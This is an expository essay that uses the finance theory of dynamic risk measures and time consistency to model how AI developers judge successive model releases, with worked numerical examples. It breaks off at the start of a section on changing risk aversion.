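# Time consistency of dynamic risk measures as a model for AI developers' successive release decisions

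## Release decisions, risk measures and the question that joins them

Since the late 1990s, financial mathematicians have developed axioms for measuring the risk of an uncertain loss with a single number. A few years later, they began to study how the numbers assigned to the same loss at different dates should relate to each other. This is the theory of dynamic risk measures, and its central property is time consistency. The theory developed around banking, but companies that develop advanced AI face a similar problem. They judge a model's risks before releasing it and judge the next model a few months later. In between, they learn more and sometimes change the rules by which they judge.

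### What happens before a release

A release decision is a developer's choice of whether to make a model available and with what safeguards. The term covers public launches and large-scale use inside the company, which carries its own risks once models do much of the research that produces their successors. Leading developers make these decisions under a safety framework, a published policy on how they assess severe risks and what they require before a release. Examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

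Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic tested how far the model could help with chemical and biological weapons, with automating AI research and with cyberattacks, and how likely it was to act against its developers' intentions. Outsiders sometimes test models too. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, examined the successor model, Mythos 5.2, and recorded its observations on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before that model's release. It had access to the model and some information from Anthropic, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR thought the model was a substantial improvement on tasks whose results can be checked, and thought it unlikely, though with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development. The check was not fully independent, because Anthropic had the opportunity to edit METR's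 summary before METR signed it off.

The developer then judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Most of these thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A higher one covers models that can replace the rare experts needed for novel weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had passed the lower threshold but not the higher one. The policy comes close to a numerical threshold only for AI research, where Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its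 research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation.

Such judgements change as evidence comes in. OpenAI at first thought that its model Astra might reach the Critical level of cyber ability in its framework. After further tests, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it did, because with the right tools and access Astra could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step.

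The developer then chooses safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, the company does not deploy a model at the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model at the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not a release is planned. Anthropic has started releasing the same model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is open to everybody and has filters that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser filters, available only to vetted users. Anthropic used the same split for version 5.2 in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Safeguards can also hinder legitimate use. Anthropic accepted that Fable 5.1's filters would stop some harmless requests in exchange for a wider margin of safety. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would also hinder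 people defending their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The last step is approval or delay. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the board, must also approve the assessment if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds given the risk that other developers' models already pose. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, its leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

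OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that the model met the Critical threshold. By then the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It had earlier halted some training, including work related to Astra, while it tightened its controls after a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic went further at the end of November, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier.

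The rules change between decisions too. Anthropic put nine versions of its policy into effect between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Version 3.4 of 8 July is still the current one on the policy's web page, which Anthropic last updated on 2 December 2026. Some of the revisions only clarified wording, but Anthropic described version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026.

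Revisions to a developer's policy make its releases hard to compare. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic published its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below a threshold for automated AI research, two weeks before it replaced the version of its policy that contained that threshold. It judged Mythos 5.1 in September, five revisions later. If a developer treats two models differently, the reason may be a difference in the models, in the evidence about them or in the criteria. A reader of the two announcements cannot easily tell which, and the revised criteria may well be better. Readers lack a standard for deciding when a later judgement is consistent with an earlier one, and financial mathematicians have proposed several.

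### One number for an uncertain loss

A bank doesn't know what its loans and bonds will be worth next year, so it has to keep some capital in reserve against losses. To set the size of that reserve, a risk measure reduces the range of possible losses to a single amount of money. Acciaio and Penner (2009) write in *Dynamic risk measures* that the purpose of these measures is to determine the minimum capital that financial institutions must hold to remain stable.

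The average loss is a poor guide to how much a bank should hold in reserve. Suppose a position loses 100 one time in fifty and nothing otherwise. Its average loss is 2, but a reserve of 2 leaves the bank 98 short when the loss occurs. A reserve of 100 would be safe, but a bank that reserved the full worst-case loss for every position could do little business. A risk measure is a rule, written R(L), that turns the uncertain loss L into one number, usually between the average and the worst case. Here L is always a loss, so a larger number is worse. Acciaio and Penner work with gains, so their signs are reversed.

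Mathematicians did not pick one such rule. They listed the properties that any sensible rule should have:

- Monotonicity: if L₁ never exceeds L₂, then R(L₁) ≤ R(L₂). A bank that takes on one more possible fine, and changes nothing else, cannot need a smaller reserve.
- Adding a sure amount: R(L + m) = R(L) + m. A certain bill of 5 raises the reserve by exactly 5.
- Convexity: R(λL₁ + (1 − λ)L₂) ≤ λR(L₁) + (1 − λ)R(L₂) for any share λ between 0 and 1. If two loans need reserves of 10 and 20, a half of each needs at most 15, because spreading money over several risks should not count against the bank.
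- Normalisation: R(0) = 0. A bank with no positions needs no reserve.

By the axiom about sure amounts, setting aside R(L) in cash leaves a risk of R(L) − R(L) = 0. If we call a position acceptable when its risk is zero or less, then R(L) is the smallest sum that makes L acceptable. Acciaio and Penner show that the set of acceptable positions also determines the risk measure completely. A decision-maker who could say "yes" or "no" to every possible position, consistently with the axioms, would therefore reveal a risk measure without naming a number. This is helpful for AI because developers publish something much closer to a list of what they will and won't accept than to a formula. The same approach covers a developer who tolerates some risk. If c is the risk tolerance, meaning the highest value of R at which the developer still accepts, then R(L) ≤ c is equivalent to R(L − c) ≤ 0.

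The axioms have a less obvious consequence. Given a technical condition on continuity, every measure that satisfies them takes the form

R(L) = the largest value, over all probability models Q, of E_Q[L] − α(Q),

where E_Q[L] is the average loss if Q is true, and α(Q) is a penalty that is larger for models the assessor takes less seriously. Suppose there are two models of a hazard that would cost 100. The first puts its chance at 1%, and the assessor takes it at face value: 1 − 0 = 1. The second puts the chance at 10%, and the assessor, who half believes it, gives it a penalty of 6: 10 − 6 = 4. The risk is 4. So the theory does not need anyone to know the true probabilities, which is just as well, since nobody knows the true probability that a new model will help somebody build a weapon. It does need the assessor to settle the penalties, and that is where much of the disagreement about AI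 risk would reappear.

### From one judgement to a sequence

The axioms go back to Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath, who described coherent risk measures in 1999. Their list was a little stricter than the one above, because it also required that doubling a position double its risk. In 2002 Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied, and separately Marco Frittelli and Emanuela Rosazza Gianin, dropped that requirement and kept convexity. Their measures allow for a position twice as large being more than twice as hard to get out of. All of this work was static, meaning that it gave each position a single risk number at a single date.

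But a bank judges a ten-year loan more than once. In 2004 Frank Riedel studied coherent risk measures over several dates, and in 2005 Kai Detlefsen and Giacomo Scandolo defined a conditional convex risk measure, which assigns a number to a loss given what the assessor knows on a particular date. The four axioms carry over almost unchanged, but "a sure amount" now means an amount already known on that date. A dynamic risk measure is a sequence of these conditional measures, R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, one for each date.

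The position that loses 100 one time in fifty can show how such a sequence behaves. Suppose that a test takes place tomorrow. One time in ten it gives a warning, and after a warning the chance of the loss is one in five. If there is no warning, there will be no loss. (One tenth of one fifth is one in fifty, as before.) For the measure take the entropic one,

R_t(L) = (1/γ) log E_t[exp(γL)],

where E_t is the average given what is known at date t, and a larger γ means more aversion to risk. With γ = 0.05, today's risk is about 27.5, far above the average loss of 2. Tomorrow it will be 68.3 if there is a warning and 0 if there is none.

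A figure can reasonably jump from 27.5 to 68.3 overnight, because the assessor has learnt something. The theory concerns whether the three figures are compatible or, as Acciaio and Penner put it, how risk evaluations at different times are interrelated. Their survey, first circulated in 2009, brought together much work on this, including a 2006 paper by Föllmer and Penner and Penner's 2007 thesis. Under the strictest of the common definitions, a dynamic risk measure is time consistent if today's risk of a loss always equals today's risk of the figure that tomorrow's measure will give it.

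In the example, tomorrow's figure is itself uncertain: 68.3 one time in ten, otherwise 0. Treat it as a loss in its own right, apply today's measure to it, and the result is 27.5 again. The sequence passes. Now let the assessor become more relaxed overnight and use γ = 0.025 tomorrow. The figure after a warning falls to about 47, today's risk of tomorrow's figure falls to 13.3, and the match with 27.5 is gone. The evidence and the loss are the same in both versions. Only the yardstick has changed, and the mismatch was there to be calculated before the test took place. (Economists use "time inconsistency" for a different trouble, plans that their makers will later have reason to abandon.)

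Applying this to AI releases means drawing an analogy between two separate literatures. Acciaio and Penner write about financial positions and capital, while Anthropic's policy calls for "a strong argument" that a model is safe enough, not a reserve. In the analogy, L is the harm that a release may cause, each date is a round of testing, and a policy revision is a possible change in the measure itself. The ease of matching these terms is not evidence that the analogy is good.

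The comparison raises two questions. The first is whether time consistency can constrain a developer's later judgements, so that a judgement made in February rules out some judgements in September. The property relates measures in a sequence fixed in advance, so a developer who is free to replace the measure in July may not be constrained at all. The second question is where the comparison fails. For instance, a bank can count its losses in money and make a bad position acceptable by setting cash aside, but holding money in reserve would not undo an epidemic.

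## What the mathematics requires of risk judgements made at different dates

In symbols, the definition of time consistency is one equation, which has to hold at every date t and for every loss L:

R_t(L) = R_t(R_{t+1}(L)).

Written like this, the property looks like a bookkeeping rule, and it isn't obvious why anybody would want it. But it is equivalent to a condition on rankings that is much harder to give up. (Whether giving it up would be irrational is a separate and disputed matter.)

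### Recursion and order

If L will be no riskier than M tomorrow, whatever the assessor learns in the meantime, then L should be no riskier than M today. In symbols, if R_{t+1}(L) ≤ R_{t+1}(M) in every state, then R_t(L) ≤ R_t(M).

The equation holds exactly when the measures preserve order. If the equation holds and R_{t+1}(L) ≤ R_{t+1}(M) in every state, then monotonicity gives R_t(R_{t+1}(L)) ≤ R_t(R_{t+1}(M)), which by the equation means R_t(L) ≤ R_t(M). For the converse, we assume that the measures preserve order and write M for tomorrow's figure R_{t+1}(L). Tomorrow M will be a known amount, so R_{t+1}(M) = R_{t+1}(0) + M = M. L and M are therefore equally risky tomorrow in every state, so each is no riskier than the other today. Hence R_t(L) = R_t(M), which is the equation. *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs* (Shapiro and Pichler, 2016) gives this proof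 and credits its second half to Artzner et al. (2007). The proof does not use convexity, so it also covers people who see no benefit in spreading risks.

Applying the equation repeatedly shows that R_s(L) = R_s(R_t(L)) for any date t later than s. The risk assigned to L in February must therefore equal the risk, as measured in February, of the figure that will be assigned in September, however many judgements come in between.

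A measure is relevant if it assigns a positive risk to every possible loss that has a positive probability, however small. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove that for a relevant, time-consistent sequence the initial measure R₀ determines all the later ones. This bears directly on whether February's judgements can constrain September's. Tomorrow's figure after a particular test result can be found from a deal that comes into force only if that result occurs, in which case the holder bears L and receives a fixed sum m. The figure is the smallest m at which the assessor would accept the deal today. With the entropic measure and the warning test of the last section, this method gives m = 68.3 after a warning, the same figure as the entropic formula.

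So an assessor who has a complete measure in February, meaning an answer to every such conditional deal, and who intends to keep to it, has already settled how to weigh whatever evidence arrives by September. This constraint is severe, but it binds only such an assessor. No developer has published a complete measure, and a single verdict on one model does very little to constrain later judgements.

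### What the strong, middle and weak forms rule out

Full time consistency is a demanding requirement, and mathematicians have studied weaker versions. Acciaio and Penner classify them using a scheme Tutsch introduced in 2008. Each version compares L with a class of benchmarks. If L is certain to be judged no riskier than a benchmark tomorrow, it must be judged no riskier today, and the same rule applies if L is certain to be judged no less risky. A wider class of benchmarks makes the requirement stricter. The strong form allows any other loss as a benchmark. The middle form allows only amounts that the assessor will know tomorrow, such as a bill of 20 after a bad test and 5 after a good one. The weak form allows only fixed amounts, such as the risk tolerance c.

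| Form | Condition | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (time consistency) | R_t(L) = R_t(R_{t+1}(L)) | Ranking L as riskier than M today when L is sure to be no riskier tomorrow |
| Middle: acceptance consistency | R_t(R_{t+1}(L)) ≥ R_t(L) | Setting today's figure higher than the prospect of tomorrow's figures warrants |
| Middle: rejection consistency | R_t(R_{t+1}(L)) ≤ R_t(L) | Setting today's figure lower than the prospect of tomorrow's figures warrants |
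| Weak acceptance | If R_{t+1}(L) ≤ c for sure, then R_t(L) ≤ c | Refusing today what one is sure to accept tomorrow |
| Weak rejection | If R_{t+1}(L) ≥ c for sure, then R_t(L) ≥ c | Accepting today what one is sure to reject tomorrow |

The weak forms suit AI developers best because they concern only yes-or-no verdicts under a fixed tolerance, so a developer can obey or break them without putting a number on anything. Roorda and Schumacher (2015), in *Weakly Time Consistent Concave Valuations and their Dual Representations*, call the two forms together sequential consistency. They explain that this means nobody should be able to predict that an acceptable position will become unacceptable, or the reverse. Suppose a developer refuses to release a model on Monday, knowing that it will approve the same release on Friday whatever the week's tests find. Then the tests cannot be the reason for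 the delay. The developer may have another reason, such as safeguards that will be ready on Friday, but a release with better safeguards is a different L, so the rule doesn't apply.

By the axiom about sure amounts, rejection consistency is equivalent to R_t(R_{t+1}(L) − R_t(L)) ≤ 0. The expression in brackets is the correction the assessor will make tomorrow, and the condition requires that correction to be an acceptable risk today. A bank that breaks the rule holds too small a reserve, because the risk of having to top it up is unacceptable by the bank's own standards. Acciaio and Penner think the property is particularly suitable for regulators, because whoever follows it stays on the safe side at each update. The assessor in the last section who became more relaxed overnight satisfied rejection consistency but broke acceptance consistency. That assessor's figure today was 27.5, while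 the risk of tomorrow's figure, assessed today, was 13.3.

The strong form combines the two middle ones and covers comparisons between any two releases, including pairs that are both far below the tolerance or far above it. Release decisions are choices among plans, so a plan that is best today should ideally remain best tomorrow. Shapiro and Pichler show that, under mild conditions, time consistency guarantees this for at least one of the best plans, but not for all of them. In a simplified version of their example, a planner who looks only at the worst case has to buy between one and two units tomorrow, at a price that will be either 1 or 4. Buying one unit whatever the price has a worst case of 4. So does buying one unit if the price is 4 and two if it is 1, so today the planner has no reason to prefer either plan. But if the price turns out to be 1, the second plan costs 2 instead of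 1. The worst-case measure allows this even though it satisfies the equation. To exclude such plans, the planner needs a stricter condition, which is that if one loss is no riskier than another after any result, and less risky after some, it must be strictly less risky today.

### A release that fails today and is sure to pass tomorrow

Average value at risk, the average loss over a fixed worst fraction of cases, is an obvious choice for somebody who cares mostly about bad outcomes. In this example, that fraction is one half and the tolerance is 20.

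A developer is about to test a model, and the two possible results, A and B, are equally likely. After A, the harm from a release will be 20 for certain. After B, it will be 30 with probability 1/4, 10 with probability 1/4 and 0 with probability 1/2.

If the test shows A, the risk tomorrow will be 20. If it shows B, the worst half of cases will be split equally between 30s and 10s, so the risk will be their average, which is also 20. The developer will therefore accept in either case.

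Today the developer has to rank all the cases together. The harm is 30 with probability 1/8, 20 with probability 1/2, 10 with probability 1/8 and 0 with probability 1/4. The worst half consists of all the 30s and enough of the 20s to make up the remaining probability of 3/8. The average harm in that half is (1/8 × 30 + 3/8 × 20) ÷ 1/2 = 22.5. This is over the tolerance, so the developer refuses.

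The judgements conflict because the measure counts different cases as the worst at each date, even though nobody has changed a standard, learnt anything or made a mistake in arithmetic. After B, the 10s are in the worst half and lower the assessed risk. Today, the 20s from A push the milder cases from B out of the worst half.

Today's average value at risk was too high for acceptance consistency in the developer's example, but it can also be too low for rejection consistency. In the warning test, the chance of losing 100 is one in fifty today and one in five after a warning. The average over the worst half is 4 today and will be 40 after a warning. Today's risk of facing that 40 one time in ten is 8, which is higher than today's figure of 4.

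Average value at risk satisfies weak rejection consistency if the worst fraction stays the same from date to date, which qualifies Acciaio and Penner's statement that it fails even the weaker forms of consistency. The worst half of the cases after A and the worst half of the cases after B together make up half of all cases, and their average harm is the average of tomorrow's two figures. Today's worst half is at least as bad as any other half, so today's figure can't be lower than that average. A developer who uses this measure with a fixed fraction will therefore never accept today what it is sure to reject tomorrow. It may still refuse today what it is sure to accept tomorrow, but that error is preferable for anyone who fears a rash release more than a needless delay.

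If the developer keeps average value at risk for today's decision, choosing a different measure for tomorrow's cannot make the two consistent. The recipe for later figures shows why. Suppose a deal comes into force only after B, and its holder bears the harm and receives m. If m is below 30, the deal leaves a net loss in some cases, and nothing else in today's worst half offsets it. Tomorrow's figure would therefore have to be 30 after B, and it would have to be 20 after A. But today's average over the worst half of those two figures is 30, not 22.5. Acciaio and Penner state the general result that no time-consistent sequence of convex measures satisfying the usual continuity condition begins with average value at risk.

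### Acceptance sets, pasted models and expected drift

Several other conditions are equivalent to time consistency, and each makes it easier to see where a particular measure fails.

One of them uses only verdicts. Write A_t for the set of positions that are acceptable at date t, meaning those with a risk of zero or less. Write A_{t,t+1} for the smaller set of positions that are acceptable at t and whose amounts the assessor will know at t+1. Time consistency is then the same as

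A_t = A_{t,t+1} + A_{t+1}.

Time consistency requires that a position be acceptable today exactly when it splits into two parts, an amount that the assessor will know tomorrow and accepts today, and a remainder that is sure to be acceptable tomorrow. A position L can be split as L = R_{t+1}(L) + (L − R_{t+1}(L)), where the second part always has a risk of zero tomorrow. In the developer's example, subtracting the tolerance gives L − 20, which has a risk of 0 tomorrow after either result. The part known tomorrow is therefore 0, which is acceptable today, and the remainder is sure to be acceptable tomorrow. L − 20 should then be acceptable today, but average value at risk gives it a risk of 2.5, above the limit of 0. A sequence of risk measures is acceptance consistent if every sum of two such parts is acceptable but some acceptable positions don't split. It is rejection consistent if every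 acceptable position splits but some sums are unacceptable. Weak acceptance consistency means that every position sure to be acceptable tomorrow is also acceptable today, so A_{t+1} is contained in A_t.

Another condition concerns the probability models behind the measure. It is simplest for coherent measures, where the assessor gives full weight to every model in a set and the risk is the highest average loss under any of them. For the average over the worst half, the set contains every model that at most doubles the probability of each case. One pastes models together by using one model for what happens between today and tomorrow and then, for each result, a possibly different model for what follows. A coherent measure is time consistent if today's set contains exactly the models that one can paste together from the later sets. Decision theorists call this rectangularity, according to Bielecki,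 Cialenco and Pitera's *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016).

Average value at risk fails both halves of the condition, and each numerical example shows one of the failures. The figure of 8 in the warning example comes from a model that doubles the chance of a warning, from 1/10 to 1/5, and doubles the chance of loss after a warning, from 1/5 to 2/5. Each doubling is allowed by itself, but pasting them together raises the chance of loss fourfold, from 1/50 to 4/50, which today's set excludes. The figure of 22.5 in the developer's example comes from a model that gives result B a probability of only 1/4 and makes a harm of 30 certain after B. An assessor who had seen B could not use that model, because it multiplies the probability of that harm by four.

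Suppose an assessor takes seriously a high estimate of the chance that tests will find a dangerous ability, and also a high estimate of the chance that people will misuse the ability if it exists. Pasting requires the assessor to take seriously the possibility that both estimates are right. An assessment could fail this requirement if two teams each described a pessimistic scenario and the summary never combined them.

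For measures that are convex but not coherent, pasting becomes a rule of addition for the penalties α(Q):

α_t(Q) = α_{t,t+1}(Q) + E_Q[α_{t+1}(Q)], with the average taken given what is known at t.

The penalty for a whole model must equal the penalty for its next-step probabilities plus the average penalty, under that same model, for its later probabilities. For the entropic measure, the penalty is 1/γ times the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and relative entropy adds up in this way. In the warning example with γ = 0.05, the model that determines today's figure raises the chance of a warning from 10% to 77% and the chance of loss after a warning from 20% to 97%. The first shift has a penalty of 25.3. The second has a penalty of 29.0 but applies only after a warning, which has a 77% chance under this model, so it adds 22.4 on average.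 The model's average loss is 75.2, and subtracting the total penalty of 47.7 leaves 27.5, the risk figure from the last section.

The remaining condition uses the idea of a supermartingale, a quantity that is never expected to rise. A risk measure is time-consistent if and only if R_t(L) + α_t(Q) is a supermartingale for every model Q, with expectations computed under Q. The assessor's reference probabilities have a penalty of zero, so under them the risk figure alone is never expected to rise, and its margin for uncertainty shrinks on average as the uncertainty does. In the entropic example, the risk figure is 27.5 today and 6.8 on average tomorrow, and the average loss at the end is 2.

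The condition must hold for every model. Average value at risk meets it under the reference probabilities, since in the warning example it goes from 4 to an average of 4 and ends at 2. But it fails under the model that doubles the chance of a warning, which today's set includes. Under that model the average of tomorrow's figure is 8, twice today's. So an outsider who saw no upward drift in a developer's risk figures would learn little about whether they were consistent. A steady upward drift would be stronger evidence of inconsistency, though bad luck could also produce one.

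### Building a consistent measure backwards

There is a mechanical repair. Start at the last date T, when the loss is known and its risk is the loss itself. Step back one date and apply that date's measure to the figure just found. Repeat until today. In symbols, with R̃ for the repaired measure,

R̃_T(L) = L, and R̃_t(L) = R_t(R̃_{t+1}(L)).

The result is a nested risk measure, which satisfies the time-consistency equation by construction, whichever measures it is built from. In the developer's example, tomorrow's figure is 20 after either A or B, so today's average over the worst half of outcomes is also 20. That is within the tolerance, so the developer accepts today, which removes the contradiction.

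Shapiro and Pichler compare a nested measure to a chain of insurance premiums. At each stage one buys cover for the next period only, at a price that allows for the premiums still to come. Acciaio and Penner prove that the nested measure gives the smallest reserves of any series that covers the final loss and in which every top-up was an acceptable risk one period earlier.

This repair can make the assessment stricter. In the warning example, the nested figure is 8, compared with 4 for plain average value at risk, because the assessor now takes the worst half of a worst half. Roorda and Schumacher object to this from a regulator's standpoint. A rule that looks at the worst 0.5% of cases each year, applied recursively over two years, yields what they call an "overly conservative" requirement, and further stages can add to it. They also conclude that one capital figure for each future state,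 however well chosen, doesn't carry enough information about that state to settle a reasonable requirement today. Shapiro and Pichler point out that the nested figure isn't always larger. In the developer's example, it is 20, compared with 22.5 for the plain measure, so the repair makes the developer more permissive.

A nested figure also depends on when news arrives. If the warning test is cancelled, so that the assessor learns nothing until the loss occurs or fails to occur, the figure falls from 8 back to 4, although the possible losses and their probabilities are the same. Beiglböck and colleagues defend this dependence on timing, arguing that two losses with the same distribution are different risks if one becomes known early and the other stays uncertain until the end. They also consider measures that depend only on the distribution of losses and the way information about them arrives.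 They prove that, under relevance and a continuity condition, any such measure that is time-consistent must be nested, meaning that it is a chain of one-period measures, each of which depends only on the distribution of the next figure. If the whole measure is coherent, each one-period measure is a mixture of average values at risk at different fractions, or the highest of several such mixtures. Nested average value at risk is thus a basic building block of these measures.

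Shapiro and Pichler describe another way to remove the conflict, which keeps today's figure and changes tomorrow's standard. In the example, the developer averages over the worst three quarters of cases after A, which gives 20, but over only the worst quarter after B, which gives 30. Weighting these results three to one instead of equally gives the same figure for today as before, 3/4 × 20 + 1/4 × 30 = 22.5. The release would now fail after B, so the developer's refusal today no longer conflicts with a certain acceptance tomorrow. As Shapiro and Pichler describe it, the decision-maker accepts more risk after encouraging news and less after discouraging news.

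But the new fractions and weights depend on the particular loss, so a different release would need different ones. Shapiro and Pichler acknowledge that one can make any problem time consistent by adjusting the measures to it. A developer free to revise its policy between releases with a particular model in mind could therefore reconcile almost any pair of decisions, but the reconciliation would prove nothing. Time consistency is a meaningful requirement only if the assessor fixes the sequence of measures without knowing which loss it will judge.

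### Why the entropic measure is almost the only choice

The entropic measure has passed every test so far. In 2009 it turned out to have hardly any competitors. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, considered dynamic risk measures that meet the following conditions:

- The measure satisfies the axioms of the last section, except perhaps convexity.
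- It is time consistent.
- It is relevant.
- It is law invariant, meaning that today's figure depends only on the probability distribution of the loss. Two losses with the same distribution have the same risk, whatever causes them and whenever they come to light.
- At every date something new happens that is independent of the past and can turn out in a continuum of ways, so that the assessor can face any distribution of bounded losses.

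By the theorem, every such measure is entropic, with the same parameter γ at every date. The limiting cases are the plain average at γ = 0 and the worst case at γ = ∞. γ can also be negative, which describes someone who likes risk, but convexity excludes this. If the assessor also wants doubling a position to exactly double its risk, only the average and the worst case remain.

The original proof requires infinitely many dates, but Beiglböck and colleagues showed that two periods are enough. The result therefore applies even to somebody who makes only a few decisions.

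A consequence that Kupper and Schachermayer mention in a remark helps to explain why the conditions are so demanding. Let L be a loss that the assessor will know tomorrow, and M an independent loss that stays open until the day after. Nothing that happens tomorrow bears on M, so tomorrow's risk of M is the same after every result, and by law invariance it equals R₀(M). Then

R₀(L + M) = R₀(L + R₁(M)) = R₀(L) + R₀(M).

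Under a time-consistent, law-invariant risk measure, the risk of a sum of independent losses equals the sum of their separate risks. Average value at risk does not have this property. Suppose L and M are independent, and each is a loss of 10 with probability 1/2 and zero otherwise. The average over the worst half of outcomes is 10 for each. Their total is 20 with probability 1/4 and 10 with probability 1/2, so its average over the worst half is 15. This is 5 less than the sum of the separate risks, because the two losses are unlikely to occur together.

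Kupper and Schachermayer derive the exponential formula using a random walk. They toss a fair coin repeatedly for a small stake and add a fixed amount to each toss so that its risk is zero. The entropic measure with some exponent γ also assigns this toss zero risk. By stopping the walk at suitable moments, they can approximate any distribution of losses as closely as they like, and time consistency implies that the whole walk has zero risk because each toss does. As the stakes shrink to zero, the measure has to agree with the entropic one for every loss.

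The result restricts anyone who would prefer another measure, because a single number, γ, fixes the assessor's attitude to every risk, from small fluctuations to catastrophes. With γ = 0.05, the figure for a one-in-fifty chance of losing 100 was 27.5. Doubling the possible loss to 200 raises the figure to about 122, more than four times as much. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 gets a figure of about 724, although its average loss is a thousandth of a unit. Someone might find the first of these figures sensible and the last absurd, but no other law-invariant measure would let them keep the first, reject the last and remain time consistent.

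So the dissenter has to give up one of the conditions. Without law invariance, they can use nested measures, whose values depend on when tests take place. Dropping law invariance also lets an assessor who doubts the probabilities work with a set of models, as long as the set is closed under pasting. It may be the most natural condition to drop for AI, because it presupposes a single agreed distribution of harm, which nobody has.

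The axiom about sure amounts could also be dropped. Kupper and Schachermayer show that without it, and with somewhat stronger conditions of monotonicity and continuity, the time-consistent, law-invariant measures are exactly those of expected utility theory. The risk of L is then the certain loss that the decision-maker regards as equally bad, and any increasing, continuous function can describe how bad each loss is. This family is far larger than the entropic one, but a known extra harm of 5 no longer has to raise the measured risk by exactly 5. A bank has more reason than a developer to object to this, because it can offset a known bill with cash.

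Weaker consistency requirements allow a larger family of risk measures. Kupper and Schachermayer cite a result by Weber, who kept law invariance and convexity but required only the two weak forms of consistency. Under mild further conditions, the measures that qualify are the shortfall risk measures. Under such a measure, a position is acceptable if its average loss, weighted by an increasing, convex function, is no higher than a fixed limit. If the average is within the limit after every possible test result, it is also within the limit today, because today's average is an average of those later averages. For example, a developer might count each unit of harm above the tolerance of 20 twice and each unit below it once, and accept if, on average, the units below at least offset the doubled units above. In the earlier example, that developer accepts today, after A and after B. The family includes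 the entropic measure but still excludes average value at risk.

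## A worked model of successive releases

A small example shows what happens when a developer's standards change between one judgement and the next. Its figures make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for any real system.

A developer has built a model and will test it tomorrow. A good result and a bad one are equally likely. If the developer releases the model, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.02 after a good result and 0.2 after a bad one. A catastrophe does 10 units of harm, and otherwise there is none. The model and its safeguards stay the same from today to tomorrow, so L is the same loss on both dates, and any change of verdict must come from the evidence or the developer's standard.

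### A fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe

The simplest standard is a fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe. Today that probability is ½ × 0.02 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.11, so with a limit of 0.05 the developer refuses. Tomorrow it accepts if the result is good, since the probability falls to 0.02, and refuses if the result is bad, since the probability rises to 0.2. Because the limit stays the same, any change from refusal to acceptance is due only to the evidence.

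Write p_t for the probability given what the developer knows at date t. Then

p₀ = E₀[p₁],

which means that today's estimate is the average of tomorrow's possible estimates. This holds for every test, because averaging tomorrow's averages gives today's average. Shapiro and Pichler add that the plain average, unlike the worst case, meets the stricter condition of the last section, so every plan that is best today stays best tomorrow.

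A foreseeable drift in the risk estimate, in either direction, is therefore an error. Suppose evaluators know from experience that each further week of testing uncovers more dangerous abilities and raises their estimate. Then their first week's estimate is too low, and they can correct it immediately by adding the usual rise. If a team regularly lowers its first estimates later, those estimates are too high.

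A sound estimate can still jump, but if it starts at 0.02, the chance that it ever reaches 0.2 is at most one in ten, since otherwise the later estimates would average more than 0.02. All of this applies to repeated estimates of the same event. If a developer's estimates rise from one model to the next because each model is more capable, that isn't drift in this sense, because each estimate is for a different release.

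A fixed limit satisfies both weak forms of consistency, because today's estimate is an average of tomorrow's.

### Moving the limit

Now suppose that today's limit is 0.1 and the developer already knows that tomorrow's will be 0.25. It rejects the release today because 0.11 is above the limit. Tomorrow it will accept the release whatever the test shows, because 0.02 and 0.2 are both below 0.25. The developer is therefore rejecting a release that it already knows it will accept tomorrow.

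A foreseen tightening has the opposite effect. If the limit is 0.15 today and 0.01 tomorrow, the developer accepts a release today that it is sure to reject tomorrow.

A smaller change in the limit may cause no inconsistency for this particular release. If the limit rises only from 0.1 to 0.15, the developer refuses today and accepts tomorrow only after a good result. But any foreseen change makes the developer's decisions inconsistent for some releases, namely those with estimates between the two limits that the test can hardly change. If the change is unforeseen, nobody could have been sure today of tomorrow's decision, so the developer has not violated time consistency, whether or not the new limit is a good one.

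The limit may also depend on the test result, as long as its expected value stays the same. Suppose it is 0.1 today and will be 0.05 after a good result and 0.15 after a bad one, which average 0.1. If a release is sure to be within tomorrow's limit, averaging over the results shows that it is within today's limit too, so the weak forms of time consistency still hold. It looks perverse for a developer to become more tolerant after bad news, but the discussion of risk budgets below shows that there can be a good reason for such a rule.

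### Changing the aversion to risk

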